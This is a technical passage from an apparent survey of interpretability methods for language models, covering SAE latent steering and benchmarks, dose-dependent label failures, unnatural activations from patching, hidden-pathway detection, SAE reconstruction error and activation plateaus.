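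Steering coefficients from different papers are hard to compare. For latents at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen test coefficients up to 400, while Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, stop at 20. Both papers define the edit as a coefficient times the latent's direction, so the coefficients are presumably on different scales.

### Measuring the result

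The simplest measure of the target behaviour is a count, such as how many words from a list appear in the text. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods from 2025, uses a language model as judge. The judge rates each text 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the target concept, whether it follows the user's instruction, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

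$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A zero on any rating makes the score zero. In one example from Jørgensen and Hansen, a model steered with a "China" latent answered a question about what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The response scored 2 for the concept and 0 for the instruction, so 0 overall. In another, a model steered with an "alcohol" latent correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added advice to drink responsibly. That response scored 1.5.

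Fluency is hard to measure. Many papers use rules that flag very short texts and words repeated many times in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which such rules flagged nothing, although the variety of words in the texts had dropped to about a third of normal. The model was repeating whole phrases instead of single words. The probability that the unsteered model assigns to the text is no better as a check, because repeated phrases are easier to predict than a real change of style.

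A single dose can also mislead, so researchers vary it. Khan and colleagues look for the smallest dose at which a latent raises the share of prompts that a model refuses by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, 88 of 100 preselected latents reached this threshold, most of them at doses between 2 and 5. At layer 36 of Gemma-2-9B, 46 of 100 never did. Refusals did drop substantially at a dose of −20, so a researcher who tried only positive doses could have concluded that these latents had no effect. (A drop in refusals is weak evidence by itself, since text that has broken down contains few refusals either.)

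### What successful steering establishes

To first order, adding αu changes the output by α times the dot product of u with the gradient. This is zero only if the two are perpendicular, so a large enough α will change the output for almost any direction u. The calculation does not use the component's natural scores. For example, in the small network that illustrated the subspace illusion, the dormant coordinate is normally zero, but adding 1 to it raises the output by 2 on every input.

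Danilov and colleagues found that steering with random directions often produces a visible effect. They first steered Gemma-3-4B with each latent, both adding and subtracting it, on three kinds of prompt. This gave six groups of 12 texts, which another language model checked for a consistent change. A latent passed if the change appeared in at least 10 of the 12 texts in two or more groups. They then ran the same test on 50 random directions per layer, at doses drawn from the latents' range. The share of random directions that passed was 72% at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22.

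Passing such a test is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model uses. The kind of effect is more informative. At layer 9, a quarter of the 108 latents that passed made the text more literary, while none of the 36 random directions did. Depending on the layer, 69% to 85% of the random directions that passed had no effect that held across most of the groups, compared with 21% to 26% of the latents.

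A latent can also steer well because of its neighbours. If two decoder directions of length one have a cosine of c, adding α times one moves the activation by αc along the other. Khan and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in the dictionary needed smaller doses. At layer 20, the rank correlation between neighbour density and required dose was −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. They suggest that the neighbours help to produce the same behaviour, which is plausible because they selected all the latents for a connection with refusal. They didn't test this by removing the part of the added vector that lies along the neighbours' directions.

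Under the definition of "used" given earlier, a latent that steers the model is used under that intervention at that dose. To claim that the model uses it on natural inputs, a researcher must also show that its score varies across those inputs and that the output responds to doses within that range. If a latent scores 0 on one prompt and 10 on another, adding 10 on the first comes close to patching, but the components that normally rise with the latent do not change.

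### Selecting latents by their effect

On AxBench, steering with SAE latents did worse than three other methods: prompting, which asks the model to mention the concept; LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights; and steering with the difference between mean activations on texts with and without the concept.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that the benchmark used the wrong latents. Researchers usually pick latents by their reading side, but steering uses only the writing side. The paper scores each latent separately on each side.

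Both scores use a list of 20 tokens. To make it, Arad and colleagues multiply the latent's decoder direction by the model's final matrix, after the usual normalisation, and take the tokens whose logits it raises most. For the *input score*, they collect up to 100 sentences in which the latent fires strongly and note the token in each where it fires most strongly. The input score is the fraction of these tokens that are on the list. A high score means the latent fires on the tokens its direction promotes.

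For the *output score*, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add a large dose, ten times the highest score of any latent on that prompt. They find the listed token that the model now ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. On a neutral prompt P is close to zero without steering, so one run per latent is enough.

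They computed both scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tend to be high and output scores are near zero. The pattern reverses in the last third, and both scores are low in the layers in between. In a plot of the two scores, most latents lie close to one axis and only a few are high on both, though the paper doesn't give a count.

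One latent at layer 8 of the smaller model fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it has no clear effect at moderate doses, but at a high dose the model writes "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces fluent sentences about hair. The first latent also affects the output, but its output score is low because "school" is not on the latent's list. A low output score therefore rules out only one kind of effect.

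Even the few latents with two high scores can have odd effects. One has "contact" at the top of its list, but the steered model keeps writing "lenses".

Keeping only latents with high output scores improved steering. The average number of listed tokens per text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4 at the strictest threshold, while random subsets of the same size brought no gain. Some of this improvement is built into the test, because the output score and the count both measure whether steering produces tokens from the same list. AxBench is a fairer test, since its judge works from a description of the concept. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B at two layers:

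| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means (AxBench) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, no selection (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, output score of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain from selecting latents, compared with the scores AxBench published. Their own run without selection scored well above those published scores, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. Compared with that run, selection multiplies the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31.

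The selected average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the threshold, while the other methods' scores cover all concepts. Someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that its latent failed. Selection helps, but the table doesn't show that SAEs nearly match LoRA on the same set of concepts.

### Interpretability and usefulness

If choosing a latent by when it fires is unreliable, dictionaries whose latents have clearer descriptions may not be better for steering. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs across three models (2 to 9 billion parameters), five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity (about 50 to 820 active latents per token).

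They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent from examples and then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured usefulness by AxBench scores, averaged over 100 latents per SAE. Kendall's rank coefficient between the two measures was 0.298. This coefficient is the share of SAE pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the measures agreed on about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with 520 or more active latents.

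Next they selected latents by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its next token. With p as the next-token probabilities, confidence is

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

and the criterion is the size of the change in C_k. Unlike the output score, it ignores which tokens gain probability.

| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
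|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new criterion beats the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper's headline figure, an average gain of 52.52%, doesn't follow from these averages. The comparison may also overstate the new criterion's advantage, because Wang and colleagues tried several groups of latents ranked by it and kept the group that steered best for each SAE.

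After selection, the rank coefficient was −0.069, not distinguishable from zero, and they conclude that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanishes. But this coefficient relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, while the earlier one relates it to the steering score itself. Suppose that selection raises one SAE from 0.1 to 0.3 and a more interpretable one from 0.2 to 0.4. The more interpretable SAE is still better at steering, yet its gain is 100% instead of 200%. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but leaves open whether the more interpretable SAEs still steer better afterwards. The solid finding is the weak positive link before selection, and it concerns whole dictionaries, so researchers can't use it to choose a latent.

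### The reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen agree that AxBench underrated SAEs, but they attribute much of this to its labels, which came from a public database of latent descriptions written by language models. They instead used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". They treated each latent as a classifier that predicts a tag when it fires on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They matched latents to the tags they predicted best, dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the best 50 pairs for each forum. They also chose a separate dose for each latent, whereas by their account AxBench used one dose for all.

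With these pairs, steering in Gemma-2-9B roughly matched AxBench's LoRA score for several forums but did worse than prompting. Steering with 100 random latents under the public labels gave results close to AxBench's, which suggests that the choice of latents and labels accounted for most of the improvement. The method, tuned on layer 32 and seven of the forums, also worked on layer 17 and the other four forums.

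The comparison with LoRA is uneven, however, because LoRA's score comes from AxBench's original concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands these simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. The method also favored the latents by picking the topics they matched best. The concept rating alone is better evidence that the labels are right, and on that rating the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed. The method failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't steer well with the available SAEs.

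Only the output score in their selection method used an intervention, and leaving it out made little difference. Latents they chose only by how well their firing matched a tag still steered the model towards that tag. They call this surprising, since an association doesn't guarantee an effect. The result also seems to conflict with the large gain Arad and colleagues found at layer 20. But the two studies set very different thresholds (0.001 and 0.1), and requiring a close match with a common topic may already remove most of the latents that a stricter threshold would.

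The result is also compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that association predicted the size of an intervention's effect very badly. They predicted small changes in the log-probability of one right answer, while Jørgensen and Hansen only needed to predict which topic would appear in the text after a large dose, tuned for each latent. Correlational evidence can be good enough to predict the topic even when it fails to predict such small changes.

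This dispute is about how well latents control a model. Prompting performs best on AxBench, but it doesn't test any component, so this result isn't evidence for or against the model using a latent. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage and see its main value in research, where a successful intervention can confirm a latent's label.

### Labels that hold only at some doses

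Testing a latent's label by steering at only one strength can be misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that activates most strongly when the model explains that, as an AI, it has no feelings. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" and steered with it on eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", collecting 96 answers at each strength.

| Dose | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
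|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Answers that loop-and-length rules flag as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

At +500 the disclaimers disappear and the model begins to talk like a philosopher about the nature of thought, which suggests that the direction does not simply produce disclaimers. The label describes when the latent fires, but not what adding more of its direction does.

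A change like this requires checking fluency, because disclaimers also disappear when the text becomes incoherent. For a second latent, labelled "metaphysical questions", the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary dropped to 1.4% at the highest dose, but 89% of the answers at that dose were repetitive loops or nonsense. For a third latent, the share rose as expected, from 0% at −1,000 to 98.6% at +500, then fell to 91.7% at +1,000 as some of the text began to degenerate.

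The disclaimer latent falls between these two. At +500, only 12 of 96 answers were free of recycled phrases, compared with 89 without steering. Those 12 answers do have the philosophical voice.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen regard a latent in Gemma-2-2B with a similar label as the clean case. At a dose of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The text was fluent, with normal variety of wording. Given the label, a negative dose should reduce disclaimers, so only the new voice is unexpected. This case is therefore better evidence that the label is incomplete than that it is wrong.

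They also screened the 50 latents in Qwen most closely associated with this kind of introspective talk and found no other case. In that model, doses large enough to change the style also degraded the text, so the researchers don't estimate how often labels fail this way. They also took their labels from the model's answers to their own prompts, and texts from a broad corpus might have suggested a better label.

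### Steering in both directions instead of ablation

Danilov and colleagues chose steering over ablation because several latents and token positions can carry the same signal. In a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour they had already tied to it. Steering adds to the signal, so the other copies can't hide its effect.

Adding and subtracting the same direction also shows which qualities it trades off against each other. One latent, for example, is active in 4.3% of the model's ordinary replies as an assistant and in every story it writes. Adding its direction makes the text more literary, and subtracting it brings back the assistant's usual manner, even in the middle of a story. When the latent fires in ordinary conversations, most often when the user is under stress, the replies can turn theatrical. In examples of such replies, subtracting the direction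 made the model sound like an assistant again. This is better evidence of natural use than steering on an arbitrary prompt, because the latent was already active.

Steering can push the model into states it doesn't normally reach, and their dose of twice the maximum is a convention they chose to make the effects readable. They therefore interpret only the direction and consistency of an effect, not how its size depends on the dose.

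If ablating a latent changes nothing but steering with it changes a lot, other latents may compensate for its removal. Or the model may not use the latent at all, even though its direction can produce the behaviour. Steering alone can't separate these explanations, but ablating the related latents together would help.

Steering with a negative dose has a different effect from ablation, not just a stronger one. Suppose a latent's maximum score is 10 and the dose is −20. On a prompt where the latent scores 10, ablation removes its contribution, while steering subtracts twice that contribution and leaves the equivalent of a score of −10, which the SAE's encoder can never produce. On a prompt where the latent scores 0, ablation changes nothing, but steering still subtracts 20 times the latent's direction.

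## When an intervention leaves the model's natural states

Ablation, patching and steering change one component and hold the rest of the activation fixed. In ordinary runs the components vary together, so the edit can produce an activation that no input would. Later layers still compute an output from it, but training never shaped their response to such activations, so the output may be poor evidence of how the model works on ordinary text.

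### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Suppose one latent scores near 10 on German text and near 0 on English text, and a second latent, for umlauts, does the same. Setting the first to 0 on a German prompt gives the pair (0, 10), which never occurs naturally, although each value is common.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching runs into this problem for almost any shape that natural activations might fill. In their simplest case, the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Let the source activation be c + (u₁, u₂) and the base c + (v₁, v₂). Patching the first coordinate gives

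$$\hat h = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \|\hat h - c\|^2 = u_1^2 + v_2^2$$

Both activations lie in the disc, so u₁² + u₂² and v₁² + v₂² are each at most r², but the sum can exceed r² when one coordinate comes from each activation. If the source is c + (r, 0) and the base is c + (0, r), the patched activation is c + (r, r). It lies r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge of the disc.

If activations are spread evenly over a disc, replacing one coordinate with its value from another random activation gives a point outside the disc about one time in ten. Rotating the axes, as PCA does, makes no difference, since a disc is unchanged by rotation. The two coordinates are already uncorrelated, so removing correlations does not solve the problem either. A large value of one coordinate still limits how large the other can be.

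If patching a coordinate never takes an activation outside the natural set, the set must contain every combination of the values its coordinates take. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural activation that has the first value and patching in the other values one at a time from other natural activations. Every step stays inside the set, so the final activation is also in the set. If the set is also convex, it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For any other convex shape, some pair of natural activations gives a patched activation outside the set.

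### How far common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues measured this for three methods in Llama-based models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first, mean-difference patching, adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. The second replaces activations with their SAE reconstructions, and the third patches subspaces learned by a version of DAS. Their main metric was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to coincide with another set.

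As a baseline, the researchers took the natural activations that the edited ones were meant to imitate and measured their distance from the natural set. This distance isn't zero, because two natural samples never coincide exactly. For all three methods, the edited activations were further from the natural set than this baseline.

The SAE result concerns full reconstructions, which drop the SAE error term. Keeping the error term and changing one latent is a different edit, so the result doesn't directly apply to it. The distance also doesn't show whether later layers respond to the difference. Grant and colleagues say the distance doesn't invalidate the methods.

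### The behavioural null space

Let ψ be the rest of the model from the edited layer onwards, and X a set of activations. The *behavioural null space* contains every change that leaves the output the same for all of them:

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x + v) = \psi(x) \ \text{for all } x \in X \,\}$$

A divergence of this kind is *harmless* to a claim about the model's output. Divergence along the causally disconnected directions in the subspace illusion is an example, because the next weight matrix maps those directions to zero.

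A change can also have no effect on the output because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose that these layers depend only on the sign of a score b, and that b rises and falls with another score a. One prompt has (a, b) = (10, 8) and another has (2, 1). Patching b from the second prompt into the first gives (10, 1). This pair never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same because b is still positive.

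Grant and colleagues use a case like this to illustrate the null space, but it fits their definition only if X is chosen narrowly. The patch changes b by −7. Adding −7 to the second prompt's b gives −6, which flips the sign, so the change is outside the null space of any X that contains both prompts. The definition can therefore exclude an edit that was harmless on the prompt where the researcher made it. They note that the null space doesn't cover every harmless divergence, and that harm depends on the claim. A change that doesn't affect the output can still alter an intermediate layer, which matters if the claim is about that layer.

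### A right answer from a hidden pathway

A divergence is *pernicious* if it undermines the claim the experiment is meant to support. It can do so by activating a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs in the context being studied but affects the output after the edit.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network with three hidden units. Each outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU:

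$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The network assigns an input to class A if n₁ + n₂ + n₃ is positive. Each class has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activations of class B.

| Activation h | n₁, n₂, n₃ | Sum |
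|---|---|---|
| A, first: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, second: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer from B to A, but they do so through different units. In the first, the whole change comes from n₃, which is zero on every natural input. The second works through n₁, which natural members of class A also use. The paper describes the patch as crossing the boundary only through the hidden pathway, but this is true only of the first patch.

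As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest point between the natural activations of class A. The answer no longer changes, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused the effect. But an average of natural activations can be as unnatural as a patched one, and the nearest point here is the mean of class A, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The sum there is 0, so the network doesn't assign this mean to class A. The second patched activation moves to the same point and also fails to change the answer, although it never used n₃.

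A hidden pathway can also change behaviour on inputs that nobody tested, which Grant and colleagues call a *dormant behavioural change*. They add a class C and a context value q to the network, so that the outputs for the three classes are

$$y_A = n_1 + n_2 + 0.5\,n_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = n_3 + q - 1$$

The model's answer is the one with the largest output, with ties between A and B going to A. For the first patched activation, n₃ is 0.5, so y_A and y_B are both 0.25 and y_C is q − 0.5. The answer is A when q is at most 0.75, and C above that. On natural inputs n₃ is zero, and the answer can't be C unless q exceeds 1.25. A researcher who tests the patch only at low values of q will always get the expected answer. But at q = 1 the same patch produces C, which no natural input would produce at that value of q.

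### Detecting hidden pathways downstream

In a real model, nobody knows which successful interventions work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such pathways in four pretrained models. A planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u^\top \tilde x - b)$$

where x̃ is the input to an MLP block after the edited layer and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the highest value that uᵀx̃ reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes uᵀx̃ above b turns it on.

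Rerunning each intervention with the planted units switched off gives the ground truth. If an intervention produced the intended answer the first time but the answer flips back in the rerun, the intervention was a *wrong-mechanism success*. The two tasks were subject–verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she" after openings such as "The king from Paris said that". The interventions included whole-activation patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS.

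Their detector, *Hidden-Pathway Contribution* (HPC), doesn't use these labels. It repeats the edited run while holding each later MLP neuron, at the last token, within the range it takes on natural prompts with the same answer. (The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.) If D is the difference between the two answers' logits and D_clamped is its value in the repeated run,

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |D|}$$

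Suppose an intervention gives a difference of 4, clamping lowers it to 1, and the natural median is 3. HPC is then (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so activity outside the natural range contributed as much to the decision as a typical prompt does. If the divergence is harmless and later neurons don't respond to it, HPC is zero.

In three of the four kinds of planted pathway, individual units leave their natural range. In the fourth, called "in-range", the pathway spreads its effect over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its range, so only their combination is unnatural. A second version of the detector addresses this case by projecting each later layer's activation, before clamping, onto the directions in which its 30 nearest natural neighbours vary.

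The table gives the AUROC among successful interventions, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector in the "distance" column measures how far the edited activation lies from the local directions of natural variation, and does not use activations from later layers.

| Model and task | Distance, all pathways | HPC, units out of range | HPC, in-range | HPC with projection, in-range |
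|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, pronouns | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, pronouns | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, pronouns | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
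| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

An edited activation's distance from natural activations, measured at the edited site, is mostly worse than guessing at separating genuine successes from those that use a planted pathway. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. Grant and colleagues had proposed a different test, which isolates the unnatural part of an edit, adds it to other natural activations, and checks whether the output changes. Its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, where 0.5 is chance.

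The high scores for HPC are weaker evidence than they seem. When a planted unit is always zero on natural prompts, clamping it to its natural range switches it off, which is nearly the operation that defines the label. The in-range pathways are a better test, and the detector is unreliable on them even with projection. The detector also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, and later layers can compensate for the clamping. Individual results are also unstable. Running one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

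In the same models without planted pathways, HPC exceeded 1 in at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions, including mean-difference edits at up to five times the natural difference. It exceeded 1 more often when Liu and Chen ran DAS with the most obvious directions excluded. In Qwen2.5-7B, when they excluded one principal component and the ordinary DAS direction, HPC exceeded 1 in 49 of the 154 successes on agreement. They call these cases candidates because no ground truth exists for them.

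In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the pathway used out-of-range units, but at most 2.6% when the pathway stayed in range. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore decent evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on neurons outside their natural range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations of in-range activations.

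### SAE reconstructions as a disturbance

Concern about unnatural activations predates these tests. In early 2024, researchers found that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. This suggested that SAE errors were unusually damaging.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but questioned the comparison with uniformly random directions, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. When they used random directions with the same covariance as real activations, the effects were much closer to those of the SAE errors. The effects were nearly equal at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, but the match varied considerably between layers. The SAE errors still disturb the model, but perhaps only about as much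 as any realistic change of the same length.

They also tested *end-to-end* SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of the activation alone. These SAEs can leave large errors in the activation with little effect on the output. When the researchers extended the error beyond its usual length in the same direction, the effect stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

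SAE errors are also far from random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. At layer 20 of Gemma 9B, restoring either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. Later layers therefore use something in both parts, which supports the usual practice of leaving the error term in place.

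A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. The usual score, R², is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the activations, so it can rise even when the error grows. If the error doubles from 10 to 20 while the variance rises from 100 to 400, R² rises from 0.90 to 0.95. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an individual's research log, reports that in middle layers, R² rises as models grow while the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour less well. A single log is weak evidence of how common this pattern is.

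### Plateaus and thresholds

Other edits also produce a flat stretch followed by a steep rise. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length. They measured the effect by the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after the rotation, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they rotated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the outputs began to change immediately.

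Heimersheim and Mendel suggest that the model corrects small errors. If it stores many features in overlapping directions, each feature interferes slightly with others, and later layers would need to suppress that interference. They acknowledge that simpler explanations are possible. They also reported that moving towards another real activation leaves the plateau sooner than moving towards an artificial one. Heimersheim later lost confidence in this result because Lee and Heimersheim found that both directions included subtracting the original activation, which has a large effect by itself.

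There is stronger evidence for the plateaus themselves. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) finds that they are much larger than the regions in which a network is exactly linear. *Activation plateaus*, a 2025 study of GPT-2 Large, moved gradually from one prompt's activations to those of a second prompt that differed only in the last token. For some pairs the output changed steadily, but for others it stayed close to the first prompt's output and then switched abruptly to the second's. Each layer made the switch sharper. Fixing the outputs of the MLP blocks at their averages removed the plateaus, but doing the same to the attention blocks made little difference.

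If a natural activation sits on a plateau, a small edit can have almost no effect even if a larger edit in the same direction changes the answer. The gradient there reflects only the flat region, so it can't be used to locate the threshold where the answer changes. That would help explain why attribution works for small edits and fails for large ones, although Guo and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

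Researchers can also use plateaus to check whether artificial activations resemble real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built activations by combining SAE latents and found no plateaus around them like those around real activations. The paper attributes most of the difference to the rules for choosing which latents to combine, since valid latents can still make an unnatural activation if they don't belong together. Reconstruction error wasn't the main reason, because moving towards the SAE reconstruction of a real activation had almost the same effect as moving towards the activation itself, with the abrupt change coming slightly later.

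### What the remedies give up

The simplest precaution is to use values from real runs, as patching and resample ablation do. Each replacement score is then natural, but its combination with the rest of the activation may not be. The proof with the disc uses only such values. Choosing a source prompt that differs from the base prompt only in the property under test preserves more of the natural correlations, but it narrows what the patch can test. Copying related components together keeps their scores consistent with each other, but the result then applies to the group and not to any single component.

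A researcher can also limit the dose to the natural range of the score. Liu and Chen's experiments show what this can prevent. They took directions that DAS had learned in unmodified models and applied them, at up to four times the natural difference, in models with planted pathways. On pronouns, when the planted pathways pushed units out of range, they supplied most of the decision in 39% to 63% of successes in the Pythia models. (Half of the planted units were designed to respond to overshooting, so these rates don't estimate the risk in an ordinary model.)

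Limiting the dose doesn't guarantee a natural activation. For example, the point c + (r, r) isn't natural, even though both coordinates are within their natural ranges. The limit also makes the test less sensitive, because an edit may stay on a plateau where the output barely changes, or redundant components may hide its effect. And experiments limited to natural doses can't show what stronger steering would do.

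The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to train the intervention to stay close to natural activations. For each patch, they average natural activations that have the variable values the edited activation ought to have. If h* is this average and ĥ the edited activation, the *counterfactual latent loss* is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat h - h^*\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h^*)$$

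They added a multiple of the new loss to the usual DAS objective. In the 7-billion-parameter model, small multiples reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, they trained one set of directions on behaviour alone and another on a version of the new loss alone. The distance along the relevant directions was 0.032 for the first set and 0.007 for the second, and accuracy was above 99% for both. The second set also transferred better to classes outside its training data.

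This method needs a hypothesis with labelled variables, and natural examples of every combination that a patch should produce. The data for the large model contained few such examples, so the researchers generated more. The target is also an average, and in the three-unit network, the average of the two class A activations is the point that the network doesn't assign to class A. Grant and colleagues note that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

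Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the later layers. They tested the penalty in GPT-2 on pronouns, with planted pathways that pushed units out of range. Without the penalty, DAS succeeded on 94% to 98% of examples, and nearly all of these successes depended mainly on the planted pathways. With it, DAS succeeded on 87% to 89%, and fewer than 5% of the successes depended mainly on those pathways. But when they barred DAS from the directions carrying the genuine signal, 92% to 100% of the remaining successes still came mainly through the planted pathways. The penalty can therefore redirect the search only if a natural route is available. Liu and Chen haven't tested it on larger models.

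Both losses change the direction that DAS learns, so neither can improve a principal direction or an SAE latent. A researcher could still apply the losses when training a mask over components or choosing a dose, or report them as a measure of how far the edit moved the model from its natural states.

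## Principal components and clusters: variance against effect

PCA and k-means choose components by variance, without using the model's output. A component can therefore have a large variance and a small effect on the output, or the reverse.

### Variance and sensitivity

Mean ablation of a direction u changes the activation by −(s − s̄)u, where s̄ is the mean score. To first order, and if the gradient of the output F is the same on every input, the mean squared change in F is

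$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta F)^2\right] \approx \mathrm{var}(s)\,\left(u^\top \nabla F\right)^2$$

The effect of ablating a direction depends on how much the score along it varies and how sensitive the output is to it. PCA maximises variance and ignores sensitivity. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and a sensitivity of 0.02, and another has a variance of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. Multiplying standard deviation by sensitivity, ablating the first typically changes the output by 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and ablating the second changes it by 1. PCA ranks the first direction higher even though ablating it has a smaller effect.

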